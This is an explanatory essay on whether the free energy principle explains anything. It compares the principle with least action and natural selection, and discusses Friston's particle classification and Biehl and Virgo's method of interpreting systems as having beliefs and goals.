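Friston and others often compare the free energy principle with the principle of least action, which physicists don't test on its own either. The action of a thrown ball is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the flight. Suppose someone throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height one second later. For simple arcs with different peaks, the action per kilogram is −3.87 for a peak of 1 metre, −4.01 for 1.23 metres and −3.81 for 1.5 metres. The minimum is at 1.23 metres, which is how high the ball goes.

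The principle of least action doesn't explain why gravity has the strength it does. A ball thrown straight up and caught one second later rises about 1.2 metres on Earth, but only 0.2 metres on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. Physicists have to put the strength of gravity into the formula, so one might think that the free energy principle is no worse off for needing an agent's preferences.

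But the two formulas contain different things. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, the action of a path is its surprisal, which depends on how far the path departs from the system's flow. For the body in the temperature example, each hour adds

(dx/dt + 2(x − 37))² / 0.32

to the surprisal, apart from a constant. A body that stays at 36.5 °C for an hour adds 3.1. One that warms at exactly the rate given by its flow adds nothing, so that is the path of least action. The paper states this openly: the most likely path is simply the flow without random fluctuations. In other words, we put the flow into the formula and get it back by minimising. As in the derivation of value, 20 °C would do just as well as 37 °C.

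One can also derive a ball's formula from its motion, but a physicist who has measured gravity with one ball can then predict the flight of another before anyone throws it. A biologist who has measured the flow of one animal's temperature can predict that animal's temperature next week, but needs new measurements for another species. The comparison would be stronger if someone could write down the action for many kinds of animal using a few quantities that we could measure separately.

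The path version also assumes that the flow stays the same over the period it describes, and leaves slow changes, such as learning, to other work. It therefore treats the flow as fixed, although we want to explain where the flow comes from.

Commenters also compared the principle to Hamiltonian mechanics, another general way of writing the laws of motion. Byrnes replied that physicists constantly encounter Hamiltonian mechanics when they solve practical problems, so it passes his test. He added that nobody would say stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics, which applies to everything, including things that don't burn hydrogen. He has the same objection to the claim that an agent learns a model of its environment "in order to minimize free energy", because the principle would also apply to a very simple organism in perfectly uniform surroundings, which might learn nothing.

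### Is natural selection a tautology too?

Friston and his co-authors have accepted the charge of tautology and compared the principle with natural selection. Colombo and Wright quote them as writing that "the tautology here is deliberate". In the same passage, Friston and his co-authors say that an organism is here because it has adaptive fitness, and has adaptive fitness because it is here.

If fitness means only having survived, the claim that the fittest survive is circular. But biologists can usually say what makes an animal fit before they count the survivors. For example, they can measure snails' shells, release crabs, and predict that the thin-shelled snails will die first, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

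Defenders of the principle have a better version of the comparison with evolutionary theory. People can invent a story about how almost any trait improves fitness, but this doesn't discredit the theory, because other evolutionary explanations have detailed evidence behind them. Researchers can similarly invent a prior to fit any behaviour, so they should look for independent evidence that the prior exists. For example, people tend to assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is brighter at the top looks like a bump. A researcher who has established this prior with discs can use it to predict how people will see a new picture.

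This is a sensible standard, and some models of perception meet it. A model of policies could meet it too, if researchers measured an animal's preferences in one situation and used them to predict its choices in another. Success would be evidence for that model but would not explain how the animal got those preferences.

The comparison also leaves out that natural selection is explanatory because it is a process with a history. We can ask which variants existed, what eliminated them and when. The free energy principle describes how a system with a given flow behaves, but not how one flow comes to replace another. To account for that replacement, proponents turn to learning or to natural selection itself.

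### Do agent and environment explain each other?

An animal and its surroundings change each other, so perhaps its policy comes from both together and it is a mistake to look for a separate origin. Friston and Ao's circular causality suggests this kind of answer. Colombo and Wright discuss a related idea, that energy from the environment continually falls on an organism's senses and gradually shapes its phenotype.

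Suppose an animal prefers 30 °C but lives in a burrow at 10 °C. It gradually warms the burrow, while its preference gradually shifts towards the burrow's temperature. If the burrow changes three times as fast as the preference, both end up at 25 °C. We need no designer to explain why they match.

If the animal had started out preferring 20 °C, however, both would have ended up at 17.5 °C. Their mutual influence guarantees that they will match, but the temperature they reach depends on where each started and how fast each changes. So the reply is right that we need not look for the whole policy in the animal or in the burrow, but we still need to know their history.

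Colombo and Wright also report an objection to the idea that a brain should mirror its environment. Prior beliefs that copy past observations too closely can lead to poor performance when conditions change slightly. Good priors are those that help an animal survive, and they don't always match how often things have happened.

### What separates an agent from a stone?

Persistence alone can't make something an agent, because a stone usually outlasts a beaver. A bead on a spring can follow the same equation as a body's temperature. Tracking the environment isn't enough either. A commenter on Byrnes's post says the principle implies that "even rocks 'learn'" about their environment, since a rock's temperature reflects the temperature outside.

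Colombo and Wright discuss a similarly thin sense of inference, in which one system infers another whenever its states reliably vary with the other's. Two pendulum clocks that hang on the same beam and synchronize would count as inferring each other. They object that this uses the word "inference" for something else.

In 2007, Friston and Klaas Stephan proposed that action distinguishes adaptive systems from others. They imagined a snowflake with wings. An ordinary snowflake melts when it drifts into warm air, while a winged one could fly back to where it is cold. This explains why we would call the winged snowflake's behaviour adaptive, but it isn't obvious what counts as action. A warm stone heats the air around it, for example, and we don't usually call that an action.

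*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, which Friston co-wrote, gives a more precise classification. It uses "particle" for anything with internal states and a blanket, however large, and distinguishes particles in three ways.

| Distinction | How the kinds differ |
|---|---|
| Inert or active | Only active particles have active states, through which their internal states influence the outside |
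| Dissipative or conservative | Only dissipative particles are subject to random fluctuations |
| Ordinary or strange | In ordinary particles, active states influence internal states directly; in strange ones, they do so only through the senses |

A strange particle has no direct access to what it is doing. On this account, when a woman moves her arm in the dark, her movement is a hidden cause that her brain has to infer from what she feels. If a particle has beliefs about its own actions, we can read it as expecting to act in certain ways and then acting to fulfil those expectations. The paper argues that such a particle looks as if it believes it is conservative, and that it therefore seeks both information and preferred outcomes.

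A stone doesn't seem to belong to any of these kinds. Each patch of its surface receives heat from both the air and the interior, so we can't sort the surface into sensory and active states. The classification therefore gives us a reason to treat the woman and the stone differently.

A thermostat is a harder case because it seems to qualify as a strange particle if we ignore random fluctuations. The heater affects the switch only indirectly, by warming the room, which warms the sensor, which changes the switch. The paper says only that strange particles "may be apt" for describing sentient behaviour, so the thermostat doesn't refute it. But the way a system's parts influence one another is probably not enough to make it an agent in the ordinary sense.

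We also can't tell from the classification what a strange particle will aim at. In the paper, the cost of a sensory path is its surprisal, given how the particle characteristically behaves. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 °C down to 15 °C makes a room at 20 °C costly without changing what kind of particle the thermostat is.

### Reading a machine as having a goal

Another group of researchers asks when we can consistently describe a system as having beliefs and goals. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) began with beliefs in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. Their interpretations assign a probability distribution to each physical state of a system. An interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the state, the assigned distribution changes as Bayes' rule requires. Some interpretations fail this test, so we can't attribute just any beliefs to any system.

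Biehl and Virgo (2022) added goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, which many active inference models use. In this paper, rewards define the goal. Under an interpretation, a system solves a POMDP if its beliefs are consistent and its actions are the best given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the system together with the decision problem an agent.

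Suppose an animal has a counter, n, that starts at 0, goes up by one after each quiet minute and goes down by one after each minute with a rustle. The animal forages when n is at least 1 and hides otherwise. We can read the counter as a belief about whether a predator lives nearby. If quiet is four times as likely without a predator, and a rustle four times as likely with one, each quiet minute multiplies the odds of safety by four. The probability of safety is 0.5 when n is 0, 0.8 when n is 1 and 0.94 when n is 2. If the animal gains 1 by foraging safely, loses 2 by foraging near a predator and gains nothing by hiding, it should forage only when this probability exceeds 2/3, which is when n is at least 1, just as its rule specifies.

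Other interpretations are just as consistent.

| Meaning of a quiet minute | Belief when n is 1 | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as likely without a predator | Safe, with probability 0.8 | To forage and avoid predators |
| Nine times as likely without a predator | Safe, with probability 0.9 | To forage and avoid predators |
| Four times as likely with a predator | Predator nearby, with probability 0.8 | To meet a predator |

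In the last row, the animal's beliefs about the world are reversed and it wants to meet a predator, but it behaves exactly the same. Virgo and colleagues point out that a system's dynamics alone can't determine which interpretation is correct.

Biehl and Virgo require an agent's beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so we can't rule out the last row on the grounds that rustles really do come from predators. They contrast this with the original work on the free energy principle, which derives a system's model from its actual environment. The original approach leaves fewer possible interpretations, but it makes it hard to describe an animal that is wrong about the world, as many animals sometimes are.

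A stone can also solve a trivial decision problem in this sense. If the reward is the same whatever happens, every action is optimal, including lying still. We could exclude such cases with a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Biehl and Virgo describe as their inspiration but don't adopt. Dennett recommends treating something as having beliefs and desires if this improves our predictions of its behaviour. It probably does for a beaver, but not for a stone, since physics already predicts that the stone will stay where it is. A later paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), also addresses how to attribute goals and beliefs to stochastic processes.

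Biehl and Virgo state explicitly that the goal belongs to the interpretation and need not exist physically in the system. They don't claim that their assumptions are realistic for living organisms, and they require exact Bayesian updating, which few animals are likely to manage. Within those limits, their approach shows more clearly than the free energy principle what we add when we say that something has a goal.

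They mention another method for identifying agents, which considers how a system came into being, and note that their own does not. That history would help with the animal and its counter, because the counter alone gives us no good reason to say that the animal is avoiding predators rather than looking for them. We would have a good reason if its ancestors had survived because they hid after rustles, or if an engineer had built it to stay away from foxes.
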